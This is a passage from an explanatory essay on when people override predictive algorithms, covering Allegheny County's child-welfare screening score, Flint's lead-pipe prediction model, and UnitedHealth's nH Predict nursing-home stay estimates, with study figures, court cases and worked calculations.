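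But staff weren't ignoring the tool altogether. Among families whose correct score made them subject to the high-risk default, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. If the notice on the screen had caused the whole increase, the share should not have risen among families with wrongly low scores, but it apparently did. Perhaps the tool's arrival made workers read the records more carefully.

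De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the records and had learned the job without a score. Workers saw no explanation of the score, and the researchers aren't sure that showing one would have been better. A list of the inputs might have revealed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The later study by Cheng and Chouldechova partly addresses the worry about workers who never did the job without a score. Those hired after the launch followed the score more closely than senior colleagues did, but the study found no evidence that they were worse at making up for the fault.

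### What hotline workers knew and what they guessed

In July 2021 researchers spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine hotline workers and four supervisors. Their paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), describes several cases in which staff had information that the model lacked. One family's high score seemed to come mainly from the father's record, but the worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described a visiting relative who was cause for concern.

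Staff also considered why someone was calling. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each report can raise the score, even though a worker who has spoken to both parents may conclude that the child is fine. Some disagreements with the score were broken-leg cases in Meehl's sense, such as a boy with a score of 20 whom a worker wanted to leave uninvestigated because he was already in custody. But custody disputes are common, so a model that gets them wrong makes a recurring error that its developers could try to fix.

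The county publishes documentation on the model but deliberately told hotline staff little about how it worked, for fear that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Workers tried to figure it out by betting on what a family's score would be and by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Another staff member compared using the tool to having "religious faith."

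Some of their guesses were right, including that earlier reports raise the score, but others were wrong or out of date. Many believed that a bigger family always meant a higher score, but in the model's formula, having more children lowers the score, other things being equal. Some thought the score ignored what the caller had alleged, but the model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018. The county had told staff little about the model, hoping to keep them from adjusting their entries to change the score, but a worker who knew about these categories described holding back when entering allegations that might unfairly raise it.

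These mistakes matter for overrides because a worker who wrongly thinks the score omits a serious allegation will count that allegation twice. Even a short list of the score's inputs would help, as it did in the demand-forecasting experiments.

Staff sometimes followed the score for reasons other than believing it. Managers met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the high-risk default, and some staff felt there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One worker said the score had never changed their recommendation, but a researcher then watched the same worker switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The worker explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low to trigger the default. Other workers found the tool useful when they were unsure, or as a check on their own prejudices about things like a dirty house.

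Supervisors could report a suspected error in the model in their written reasons for an override. Some had given up because the replies only explained why the score was right. If managers treat every override as a failure to understand the model, they lose one of the few ways to find its errors.

### Two comparisons of the racial gap

About 13% of the county's residents are Black, but roughly half of the neglect reports involve a Black child. Two studies of the tool's effect on this disparity seem at first to contradict each other. According to one, the workers reduced a gap that the tool would have widened, and according to the other, the tool reduced a gap that the workers had produced.

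*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating all children who scored 15 or more and no others. The table shows the percentage of referred children selected for investigation under each approach, excluding cases in which staff had no choice.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
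|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5 | 41.2 | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8 | 52.8 | 9 |
| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 71 | 51 | 20 |

Staff disagreed with the hypothetical rule in both directions. Of all Black children, they turned away 22.3% whom the rule would have investigated and investigated about 13% whom it would have turned away. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and 19.5%. Some of these decisions were not overrides, because the real tool makes no recommendation for many middle scores. A cut-off of 15 makes the gap look larger than most other cut-offs would, but staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off from 10 up.

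Most of the workers who discussed the racial gap said they hadn't set out to narrow it. They thought the tool overstated the risk for families with long histories in public systems such as courts and clinics, so they gave those scores less weight. Black families are more likely to have such histories. Some workers also considered race when judging whether the person reporting a family might be biased.

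Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, asked what changed when the tool arrived. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it on other projects, which they disclose. If B and W are the percentages of reports involving Black and white children that staff investigated, the effect they measure is

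(B_after − W_after) − (B_before − W_before).

In the table, the gap fell from 11.3 points to 9, a drop of 2.3. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a longer period, 2010 to 2019, and counted reports instead of children. They found a drop of 3.3 points from 10.9. The two studies therefore have broadly similar results, and they differ because one compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, while the other compares them with staff before the tool was introduced. The gap was smaller when staff used the tool than it was for either staff or the tool alone.

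The high-risk default appears to explain much of how a tool with a 20-point gap of its own could narrow the gap between the groups. Before 2016, staff investigated high-scoring Black families more readily than white families with equally high scores. After the default came in, staff investigated a larger share of high-scoring families, though still far from all of them, and the racial gap among these families shrank by 6 points, or about two-thirds. The default seems to have narrowed the gap partly by adding white families to those investigated. The share of reports that staff turned away but that involved a child who entered foster care within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children.

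The effect on removals is less certain. The researchers could use abuse reports as a comparison because the county investigates all of them, whatever the score. The Black–white gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.8 percentage points after neglect reports and by 0.1 after abuse reports. The difference, 1.7 points, is 48% of the earlier gap of 3.5. But the margin of error runs from roughly no effect to closing the whole gap, and the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A simpler before-and-after comparison gives a similar and more precise figure, but that figure could also reflect other changes in the county at the time.

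That difficulty also applies to the 3.3 points, because there is no comparison group for the decision to investigate. Cheng and colleagues note that other policies changed around the same time and doubt that anyone can attribute the narrower gap to the tool with confidence. The overall gap widened again in later years but stayed smaller among the highest-scoring families. The lasting reduction in that group suggests that the default had an effect, since a general change in attitudes should have affected the other families too.

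Neither study settles how many overrides there should be. Overrides kept the gap well below what the tool alone would have produced, but the gap fell most among the highest-scoring families, where staff were least free to depart from the tool. Results in the bail courts also depended on which recommendations the judges overrode and on what grounds.

### What families can see and challenge

Rittenhouse and colleagues write that nobody outside the screening process sees the score, so parents presumably don't either. Keeping it from investigators makes sense because the tool predicts whether a child will be removed from the home, and an investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might be quicker to seek removal. That would make the prediction come true and the tool look more accurate than it was. That concern doesn't justify keeping the score from parents.

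An explanation of the score would help parents mainly after the first decision, since they usually don't know before then that anyone has called the hotline. The tool draws on past records each time someone makes a new report, so a mother who learned that her score was based partly on the records of a man she hadn't seen for years could ask the county to correct the file before the next call.

Complexity is a weak reason to give families no explanation. In 2018 the county switched to a model fitted with LASSO, a standard method that drops the less useful inputs and gives each of the rest a weight. The county could therefore list the inputs that raised a family's score the most, and that list would accurately reflect how the model produced the score. Privacy is a harder problem because the inputs cover everyone in the household, so explaining a score to one parent could reveal the other's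 psychiatric treatment.

Other places have made different decisions about such tools. Larimer County, Colorado, tested one in a randomized trial, which Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills described in 2022. Workers saw the score for only some reports. According to a summary by Rittenhouse and colleagues, showing the score reduced both racial disparities and the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Only 4% of children in Larimer's system were Black, so the reduction in disparities may not carry over to Pittsburgh. Oregon dropped its tool because of concerns about racial equity, according to the Associated Press article *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). Good results in Allegheny or Larimer don't prove that Oregon was wrong to drop its tool, because its tool, staff and rules were different.

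The same article reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints in late 2022 because they were concerned that the Allegheny tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Federal civil rights lawyers had encouraged some of the complaints. At various times the tool had used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and data on a federal benefit for disabled people. The county had removed some of these inputs over the years. It replied that the data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need extra support. The Associated Press reported the Justice Department's interest but no finding that the tool had discriminated.

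The county's reply addresses only part of the complaint. If officials had been too quick to remove children from disabled parents in the past, a parent's disability would predict removal for that reason, and the tool's accuracy would be evidence of the earlier unfairness.

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors in 2024, alleging a conspiracy to end their parental rights because of their disabilities. As WPXI (2026) describes it, the lawsuit is about the county and its staff, not the screening tool. According to the suit, the Hackneys took their baby to a doctor because she wouldn't take her bottle, a medical professional reported them, and a foster family later received legal custody. On March 31, 2026, a federal judge rejected the defendants' argument that the Hackneys couldn't sue them over their actions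 and let the case go forward, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

### Whether removal is the right thing to predict

The county wants to know which children are in danger, but its records don't measure this directly. The first version of the tool therefore predicted two recorded events, removal from home and another call to the hotline. The county stopped predicting repeat calls because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, such as feuding parents. Removal is a better measure because a judge has to order it, but it still depends on what officials decide.

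Let M mean that a child suffers serious maltreatment and R that a court removes the child. For a family with records x,

P(R | x) = P(M | x) × P(R | M, x) + P(not M | x) × P(R | not M, x).

Suppose two families each have a 20% chance of serious maltreatment. In the first, officials would remove the child in 50% of cases with maltreatment and 1% without it, so the chance of removal is 10.8%. The second family uses public clinics and has a caseworker who already knows them, so officials would notice more and act sooner. If the percentages there are 70% and 5%, the chance of removal is 18%. The second family gets the higher score, although both children are in equal danger. (All these figures are invented.)

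Hotline staff raised several versions of this objection. One told the researchers that the risk of removal is bound to rise when the agency gets involved, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children." Others said that courts often place teenagers in foster care after family conflicts that involve no abuse, and that many children in real danger never leave home. Staff also thought two years was the wrong period, because they wanted to know whether there was food in the house and whether the child was safe that night.

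The county chose the longer period to make staff consider risks that the latest phone call might not reveal. This aim is reasonable and can justify using the score alongside a worker's judgment about immediate safety. Whether it justifies an automatic default is less clear, because a family can have a high long-term risk without having a problem that an investigation this week would solve.

Some evidence suggests that the score measures more than officials' habits. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which children with higher scores were more likely to go to hospital with injuries, an outcome that hotline staff don't decide. The Larimer trial is stronger evidence because it measured injuries after workers had used a score, but it tested a different tool, which only gave workers information.

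Most accuracy comparisons can't help here because they use the disputed outcome as the standard. By one such measure, a hypothetical rule of investigating every score of 15 or more was right 51% of the time, and staff were right 46.5% of the time. An investigation counted as right only if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the family again within two months, so a visit that led a mother to accept help and keep her child counted as a mistake. Cheng and colleagues say anyone using such figures may be judging workers on "a game that they are not playing."

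As with the pneumonia patients, staff need a comparison that the score doesn't provide. They have to decide whether a child will be better off if someone investigates, and they can't infer that from a high chance of removal. The county is considering showing separate scores for different outcomes, so that a single number would at least no longer represent every kind of danger. A score for injuries would be closer to what staff worry about, but serious injuries are rare and neglect often causes none.

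### A limited budget of overrides

The "unspoken limit" that some staff described is a crude way of rationing overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should use a limited number of them. In their model, a worker faces a series of cases and can override the default in only K of them. Each time, she sees how much good an override would do, and has to decide whether to use one now or save it. She should override if the gain Δ satisfies

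Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where τ is the number of cases left, including this one, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total benefit she can expect from the cases still to come. The right-hand side is what one more override would be worth to her later.

Suppose she has two cases and one override left. Overriding offers no gain in half of all cases, a gain of 1 in 40%, and a gain of 10 in 10%. Saving the override for the second case is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.4 on average, so she should pass up a gain of 1 on the first. If half of all cases offered a gain of 1 and the rest nothing, saving it would be worth only 0.5, so she should use it on the first case that offers a gain. Multiplying every gain by a thousand changes neither decision. How often she should override depends on whether a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest.

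Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign families to shelters or longer-term housing. Overrides shifted towards whichever kind of housing had free places. They were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, perhaps because caseworkers were spending a budget or because more people asked for help then. Nobody has tested the idea on a child-neglect hotline.

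A fixed budget of overrides is attractive at the hotline because investigations take staff time. Supervisors would have to save their overrides for the families who would be most harmed by a needless visit or most helped by a necessary one. But in the model, workers can see how much good an override would do, while hotline staff were often guessing. The model also treats the need for overrides as steady. When the software fault produced wrong scores, staff needed more overrides than usual without knowing why, and they might have run out under a strict limit.

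With a monthly limit on overrides, supervisors would also treat similar families differently. A supervisor could override a recommendation to investigate one family on the 1st of the month, but have no overrides left for an identical family on the 30th, who would then be investigated. That would be hard to explain to the second family, and the reason would have nothing to do with their child.

The county also plans to tell staff when their overrides tend to improve decisions and when they make them worse. This is closer to Meehl's idea of judging clinicians by their record, and it wouldn't penalize someone for overriding often if she was usually right. It would also be a considerable change. Before the tool arrived, hotline workers almost never learned what happened to a family after they made a recommendation, unless a child died or nearly did.

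## Lead pipe replacement in Flint, where the city set the model aside

Flint, Michigan, began replacing the lead pipes that carried water into its homes in 2016 and finished in 2025. Early on, crews used a model that predicted which homes had lead pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using it, partly because officials thought residents would never accept being passed over on a computer's advice. Crews dug at more than 10,000 homes that year and found fewer than 1,600 hazardous pipes. A group of local pastors was among those who went back to court over the slow removal of the pipes.

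### Buried pipes and unreliable records

In April 2014 a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint's water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River to save money. Officials didn't treat the new water properly, so it corroded the pipes and picked up lead, which is especially dangerous to young children. Much of the lead probably came from service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water main. The city set out to replace all the lines that contained lead or galvanized steel, but it didn't know where they were.

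The water department had old annotated maps and over 100,000 index cards. The cards recorded plumbers' work in pencil, and nobody had sorted them by address or year, according to the program's first head, whose account appears in Greiling's *Flint's journey to data science, part I*. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the city's records with lines that crews had since checked. Of 1,489 homes listed as having copper, about a quarter had lead or galvanized steel in at least part of the line.

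Wrong guesses were expensive. Contractors received about $5,000 for replacing a line and $2,500 for digging one up and finding only copper. Hydrovac trucks, which loosen soil with a jet of water and suck it out, could expose a small section of pipe for as little as $250 per home, but they couldn't dig through pavement and failed in 20% to 25% of attempts.

### How the model chose where to dig

Abernethy and colleagues began working with the city in the summer of 2016. Their system repeats four steps:

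1. **Predict.** A model made up of many decision trees estimates each home's chance of having a hazardous line. It learns from homes that crews have already checked, using facts about the property, the old records and water tests. A second statistical layer adjusts for location. Where crews have checked few homes in a precinct, it pulls that precinct's estimate towards the city average.
2. **Inspect.** Hydrovac crews check a sample of homes. The purpose is to improve the model, so the system favors homes where a check would be most informative, typically those with a risk near 70%.
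3. **Replace.** Excavation crews go to the homes with the highest estimated risk.
4. **Update.** The results of both kinds of visit go back into the model.

The inspections matter because a model trained only on likely lead pipes will predict lead everywhere. In the fall of 2016, crews found lead in 165 of the first 171 excavations in one phase, but the city had picked those homes because they were high-risk, and most were in three neighborhoods. That November, the researchers estimated from the early digs and the city's records that 20,600 to 37,100 lines would need replacing. Crews eventually replaced fewer than 11,000, although the program covered only homes with recent water accounts and about a third of Flint's homes were vacant.

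The prices also show when an inspection is worth paying for. If p is the chance that a line is hazardous, sending an excavation crew straight to the home wastes an average of $2,500 × (1 − p). A $250 inspection therefore saves money if

2,500 × (1 − p) > 250,

which means whenever p is below 90%. If a quarter of inspections fail, the threshold drops to about 87%.

The model was right about 91.6% of the 1,606 homes kept out of its training. Its discrimination score averaged 0.94 out of 1. The paper reports the two error rates inconsistently. In the only version that fits the overall accuracy, the model caught about 97% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. The full system cut unnecessary replacement visits from 18.8% to 2% in a simulation using homes that crews had already checked. The researchers estimated that this would save about $11 million over 18,000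 replacements, enough to pay for about 2,100 more.

That was a simulation, though. Abernethy and colleagues write that officials used their work to manage the hydrovac inspections, but that it had less influence on which homes got replacements because those decisions were more political. So the model was not the only reason for the program's early success.

### What happened without the model

In late 2017 the city hired AECOM, a national engineering firm, to run the program. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint*, first published in The Atlantic, reports that AECOM didn't use the model's predictions. Between January and August 2018 its contractors dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found hazardous lines at 46 of them, or 4%. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted a rate of 80%, they dug at only 163 homes and found hazardous lines at 156, or 96%.

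*Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) reports that in the five voting precincts where crews dug most in 2018, they found about 130 hazardous lines in 1,565 digs, while the model's forecasts implied about 300. In the five precincts with the highest predicted rates, crews dug just 74 times. The model overstated the risk in the safer areas but correctly identified which areas were safer. All three authors helped build the model and have since worked for BlueConduit, a company that sells such predictions to other cities.

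Webb and colleagues also show how quickly the cost rises as crews find less lead. If r is the share of digs that find a hazardous line, and a dig that finds only copper costs $3,000 (slightly more than in the earlier paper), then replacing N lines costs

C = 5,000N + 3,000N × (1/r − 1).

The table applies this formula to each year's results. It overstates the cost for 2018, because crews used cheaper hydrovac inspections for part of that year.

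| Period | Homes checked | Lines replaced | Hit rate | Cost per line replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% | about $6,300 |
| 2018, without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% | about $22,200 |
| 2019, to November | 3,863 | 1,413 | 37% | about $10,200 |

The hit rate fell from 70% to 15% partly because the city dropped the model, but also because crews had worked in the areas with the most lead in 2017, leaving less to find. Running totals in BlueConduit's *MLive*, a post about a newspaper report, imply that by the end of 2017 crews had checked about 9,900 homes and replaced about 6,500 lines. The final totals were 28,000 and nearly 11,000, according to *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that sued the city together with the pastors. So about 18,000 homes were left to check at the start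 of 2018, and roughly 4,500 of them, or one in four, had hazardous lines. Even if crews had found every one of those lines, the hit rate for 10,531 digs would have been only 43%.

But crews digging at random would have found about 2,600, a thousand more than they did. Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019) reports that an analysis submitted to the court also concluded that the 2018 method did worse than random choice.

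With the model, 10,531 digs might have found nine in ten of the 4,500 remaining hazardous lines. That estimate seems cautious, since the digs would have covered more than half of the remaining homes and the model had identified 97% of hazardous lines in testing. Crews would then have replaced about 4,000 lines in 2018, some 2,500 more than they did. But roughly 1,200 of the 4,500 lines turned up only after October 2020, and crews may not have been able to reach those homes sooner. They needed residents' permission, and in 2019 work in the ward with the highest predicted rate of hazardous lines stopped until the city hired an archaeologist, according to BlueConduit. Without those 1,200 lines, the model would have led to about 1,400 more replacements in 2018. Either way, well over a thousand households probably kept a hazardous pipe longer than necessary.

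### Why the city changed course

The city set the model aside partly because of a bad handover. AECOM's contract began about three months after the previous team's had ended, so the two never worked together. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, sent five emails to AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, between January and May 2018 and got no answer. Wong said his firm had received only a map colored by risk, while Schwartz said his team had offered a probability for every address. That August, Bridge Michigan reported that Wong had said in a sworn statement to the court that he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict what such old pipes were made of. An appendix to his statement contained a map based on the model's predictions. AECOM may never have seriously considered the model, let alone decided to override it.

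Mayor Karen Weaver made deliberate choices about where and how to dig. She asked AECOM to work in every ward because, Wong said, the city "did not want to have to explain to a councilperson" why a district had no crews. Residents had complained that workers did a neighbor's house and skipped theirs, so she had crews dig at every house in the chosen areas. Then, in mid-2018, workers found lead in lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes. Weaver switched to full excavation, which she said gave residents "a 100 percent guarantee," and the city now aimed to excavate at every home with an active water account. Otherwise, Wong said, the city would have to ask people to trust a computer model, and they were "just not going to trust that."

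Wanting certainty is a good reason to dig at every home eventually, but it doesn't explain why crews went to the Second Ward before the Fifth. In Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, Schwartz supported checking every line and recommended the model only for deciding which to check first, so the city could have used the model and still been certain about every home.

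The complaints about skipped houses and neglected wards are a better argument against following the model's order. At first, the legal settlement governing the program required the city to dig at only 18,000 homes, and the state's funding was limited, so a family near the bottom of the list could not be sure a crew would ever come. The city later had to cover all of the roughly 28,400 eligible homes, which meant that families low on the list would wait longer but would still be reached.

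These reasons rested on two of the three grounds for overriding, that the model served the wrong aim and that residents were owed reasons. None depended on anyone predicting more accurately than the model where the lead was. The second ground is weaker than it sounds, because the main reasons for a home's score were easy to give. The most informative facts in the model were a home's age, value and location, and older and cheaper homes were more likely to have lead. An official couldn't have traced one home's score through all the decision trees, and these three facts might not fully account for it. But the official could have told a family in a newer neighborhood that their house was built after the city had mostly stopped using lead, or that crews had dug at 417 homes in one nearby precinct and found almost none.

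### Residents who wanted the model back

Concerned Pastors for Social Action, resident Melissa Mays, NRDC and the ACLU of Michigan had sued the city and the state in January 2016. They won the settlement in 2017 and returned to court in 2018. One of the pastors, Allen Overton, said that what mattered was how many lead pipes the city removed, not how many holes it dug. At a council meeting on extending AECOM's contract, another resident, Arthur Woodson, said of the city, "They should've been using the model." He also complained that residents had never been able to speak to AECOM.

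Some residents resented being skipped, while others thought the city was wasting time on copper pipes. Officials spoke for the first group when they said that citizens wouldn't trust a model, but they seem to have inferred this from complaints instead of asking residents to choose between replacing pipes with the model and without it.

In February 2019, the city agreed to return to the model. Under the terms described in NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, crews had to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses that the model rated most likely to have hazardous lines, with limited exceptions, and the city had to report progress monthly. By November, crews had found hazardous lines at 64% of the listed homes they checked and at 3% of the others. Combined with the year's totals, these rates imply that about 1,700 of the 3,863 digs were at homes not on the list, which is why the overall rate was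 only 37%.

In 2020 the city wanted to skip almost all of the 180 homes in two neighborhoods, University Park and Smith Village, because its records suggested that they were too new to have lead, but the plaintiffs insisted on digging. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) notes that the model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of those homes, and that crews had already found them in three of eight digs there. Judge David Lawson ruled for the plaintiffs, reasoning that the likelihood of finding lead at a home affected how urgently the city had to dig there, but not whether it had to.

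The plaintiffs were being consistent when they accepted a prediction as a reason to ask someone to wait, but not as a reason to leave a pipe unchecked forever. A wrong prediction makes a family wait longer in the first case, but in the second it could leave them drinking from a lead pipe they believe is copper.

Returning to the model didn't fix the program's other problems. Crews had checked 26,106 homes by October 2020, but the last 2,000 or so took almost five more years. The city kept missing deadlines, and in March 2024 the court found it in contempt. The state agreed to take over that July, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Safe Water for the People of Flint*, and the required replacements were finished in June 2025.

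### What a distrusted government owes its residents

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people who hold power must be able to explain how they use it, including any computer systems they rely on. The explanation must let members of the political community judge whether officials are using that power legitimately. On this view, Flint owed an explanation to all its residents, not just the family whose house a crew had skipped.

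The duty was especially pressing in Flint because officials had dismissed people's complaints about the water while it was poisoning them. Judge Lawson said that the last time residents had trusted the government with their water, "things did not work out so well." Weaver has since said that residents distrusted the government more than the model. If so, telling them the model was accurate wouldn't have been enough, because the same government would have been vouching for it.

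A stricter rule, that a government with this history may act only on reasons its residents accept, is hard to apply because residents didn't agree. "We are working in every ward" might satisfy someone in the Second Ward, but it's a poor answer to a family in the Fifth with a small child and a pipe that is probably lead, and that family was owed reasons too. Dimple Chaudhary, an NRDC lawyer, complained that the city couldn't explain how it was choosing where to dig. In that respect, the override left residents worse informed than they would have been under the model.

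It's harder to say how much the delay harmed the families who waited. By 2018 the city was treating its water to limit corrosion, and filters had been provided under the settlement. State regulators calculated that nine in ten samples from high-risk homes in the first half of 2019 had at most six parts per billion of lead, below the 15 at which federal rules then required action. The city's sampling was poor, however, and filters protect only families that use and maintain them. The delay probably did much less damage than the original contamination, but it still exposed the children in those homes to an avoidable risk.

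An elected mayor can reasonably accept some inefficiency to treat neighborhoods fairly. That is a value judgment, and the researchers had no special authority to make it. But the settlement the city had already agreed to limited Weaver's discretion. According to NRDC's *City Misleads Flint Residents*, it required crews to target the homes most likely to have hazardous lines. The city could have tried to renegotiate that requirement openly. It owed residents a public account of the order of work and the reasons for it, which it could have given without dropping the model.

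### What might have won consent

Wong assumed that the city had to work around residents' distrust. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that such distrust can change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether explaining a model makes people as willing to use it as letting them adjust it does. Their 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, and earned more for accurate predictions. One group had to choose between using a model's forecasts unchanged and doing without them, and 51% chose the model. A second group could move each forecast by up to 50 bikes if they chose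 the model, and 74% chose it. Some people in each group also saw graphs of how the weather, the time and other inputs changed the forecast. Of those who saw the graphs, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations. Participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, so some may have paid little attention. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model. Their average error was 110 bikes, compared with 128 for those who couldn't. But the model's average error was about 80, so most people would still have done better by following it exactly.

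Participants who adjusted a bike forecast risked only their own bonus, but a resident who moved up Flint's list would have pushed someone else down it. People who distrust a government may also not care how its model works. Still, the results suggest that giving residents some say in where crews went might have won over more of them than telling them about the age of their homes.

The city had enough digs to do that. If it had set aside 2,000 of the 10,531 digs in 2018 for council wards and residents' requests, about 8,500 would have remained for the model's list, nearly twice the number of hazardous lines still in the ground. Crews would have worked in every ward, and the families at greatest risk would hardly have waited longer. The council could also have debated the size of the reserve in public, which is easier than debating a model's settings.

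Residents eventually got explanations too. In 2019 one of them asked for a map of the pipes, and the researchers and NRDC released one in 2020, two years after officials had concluded that people wouldn't trust the model's predictions. According to NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, the map showed residents those predictions for the first time. Clicking on a house brings up a short account of what is known about its pipes. It is written in paragraphs because the designers wanted people "to have a story," as one of them told BigDataWire in *How Data Science Is Fighting the Flint Water Crisis* (2020). The map also links to the form that residents used to permit a dig.

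A firm date for the dig at their own home might have been worth more to a family low on the list than a map or a vote. But the family would have had to believe that the city would keep to that date, and Flint later missed its deadlines repeatedly.

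## Nursing-home coverage and an insurer's length-of-stay predictions

Many older Americans leave the hospital for a few weeks of nursing and therapy in a nursing home. If they belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the federal Medicare program, the insurer decides how long to pay for this care. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, whose algorithm nH Predict estimates how long each patient will stay. In 2023 journalists reported that naviHealth pressed its staff to end stays on the predicted date. UnitedHealth says that only doctors refuse coverage and that these doctors don't rely on the prediction.

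### From an estimate to a review date

The health news site STAT investigated the nH Predict algorithm in a series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The algorithm takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, and finds similar people in a database of 6 million patients. It then produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that nH Predict also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital.

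Outsiders can't check how naviHealth's algorithm predicts length of stay because its workings are secret, which would be an obstacle even if the model were simple. When Ross and Herman wrote, naviHealth had published no study of the algorithm's accuracy. A hospital worker said that when she asked insurers to explain refusals, they told her, "That's proprietary."

Insurers had good reason to question long nursing-home stays. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Nursing homes earned more from longer stays, and for decades some kept patients as long as they could, sometimes billing for care nobody needed. naviHealth offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital in return for a share of the savings, so both it and the insurers earned more when stays were short.

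According to UnitedHealth, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the prediction to help decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies for coverage, although the schedule is up to her clinical judgment. At the review, she can approve more days but can't refuse them. If she isn't sure that the patient qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, for a decision.

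### Dolores Millam's broken leg

Dolores Millam, a Wisconsin woman insured by UnitedHealthcare, broke her leg in the summer of 2020. She entered a nursing home on August 3 with a doctor's order to keep off the leg for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, until about August 18. A couple of days after that, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, she received notice that payment had ended. She still couldn't put weight on the leg, and staff were moving her with a lifting harness.

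Millam's daughter, Holly Hennessy, kept her in the home and appealed, but they lost twice. Livanta, an independent organization that reviews such appeals, found no "medical issues to support the need for daily skilled nursing care." Millam went home in late October with a bill of almost $40,000. On November 25, a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for ending coverage and that Millam's treatment should be paid for in full.

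The patient had a broken leg, and this was also a "broken-leg case" in the technical sense, meaning that a known fact justified overriding the prediction. The doctor's order alone ran about four weeks past the predicted date, which a reviewer could see without understanding nH Predict. Livanta's view still had some basis, because Medicare pays for a nursing home only if the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and can't practically get it elsewhere. A patient who mainly needs help with washing and dressing may not qualify. The records don't prove that the prediction caused the refusal, though the timing suggests it did.

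Hennessy said she made about 100 phone calls to find out why payment had stopped and where her mother could go. She needed to know which of Medicare's requirements her mother no longer met. An account of how the algorithm matched patients wouldn't have helped her much. According to UnitedHealth's filing, patients get a notice when coverage is ending, but they get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. A family therefore has to decide whether to appeal before seeing the insurer's full reasons.

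### The 1% target

STAT obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected (Health Care Uncovered, *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care*). Employees were pressured to keep almost exactly to the predicted stays or be fired, according to the Online Journalism Awards' entry for STAT's series, *Denied by AI*. The company also told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), Herman said some employees described a "moral crisis" in which the algorithm led to unfair refusals.

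Under a 1% margin, a coordinator with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 15 days, could exceed the projected total of 300 days by only three. One patient who needed ten extra days would put her over unless others left early. STAT describes the target as applying overall, and such cases could balance out across thousands of patients. But if the predictions had been right on average, the company would have come close to the target without pressing anyone. The pressure suggests either that staff thought patients needed longer than the algorithm projected, or that managers applied the target to groups too small for long and short stays to balance out.

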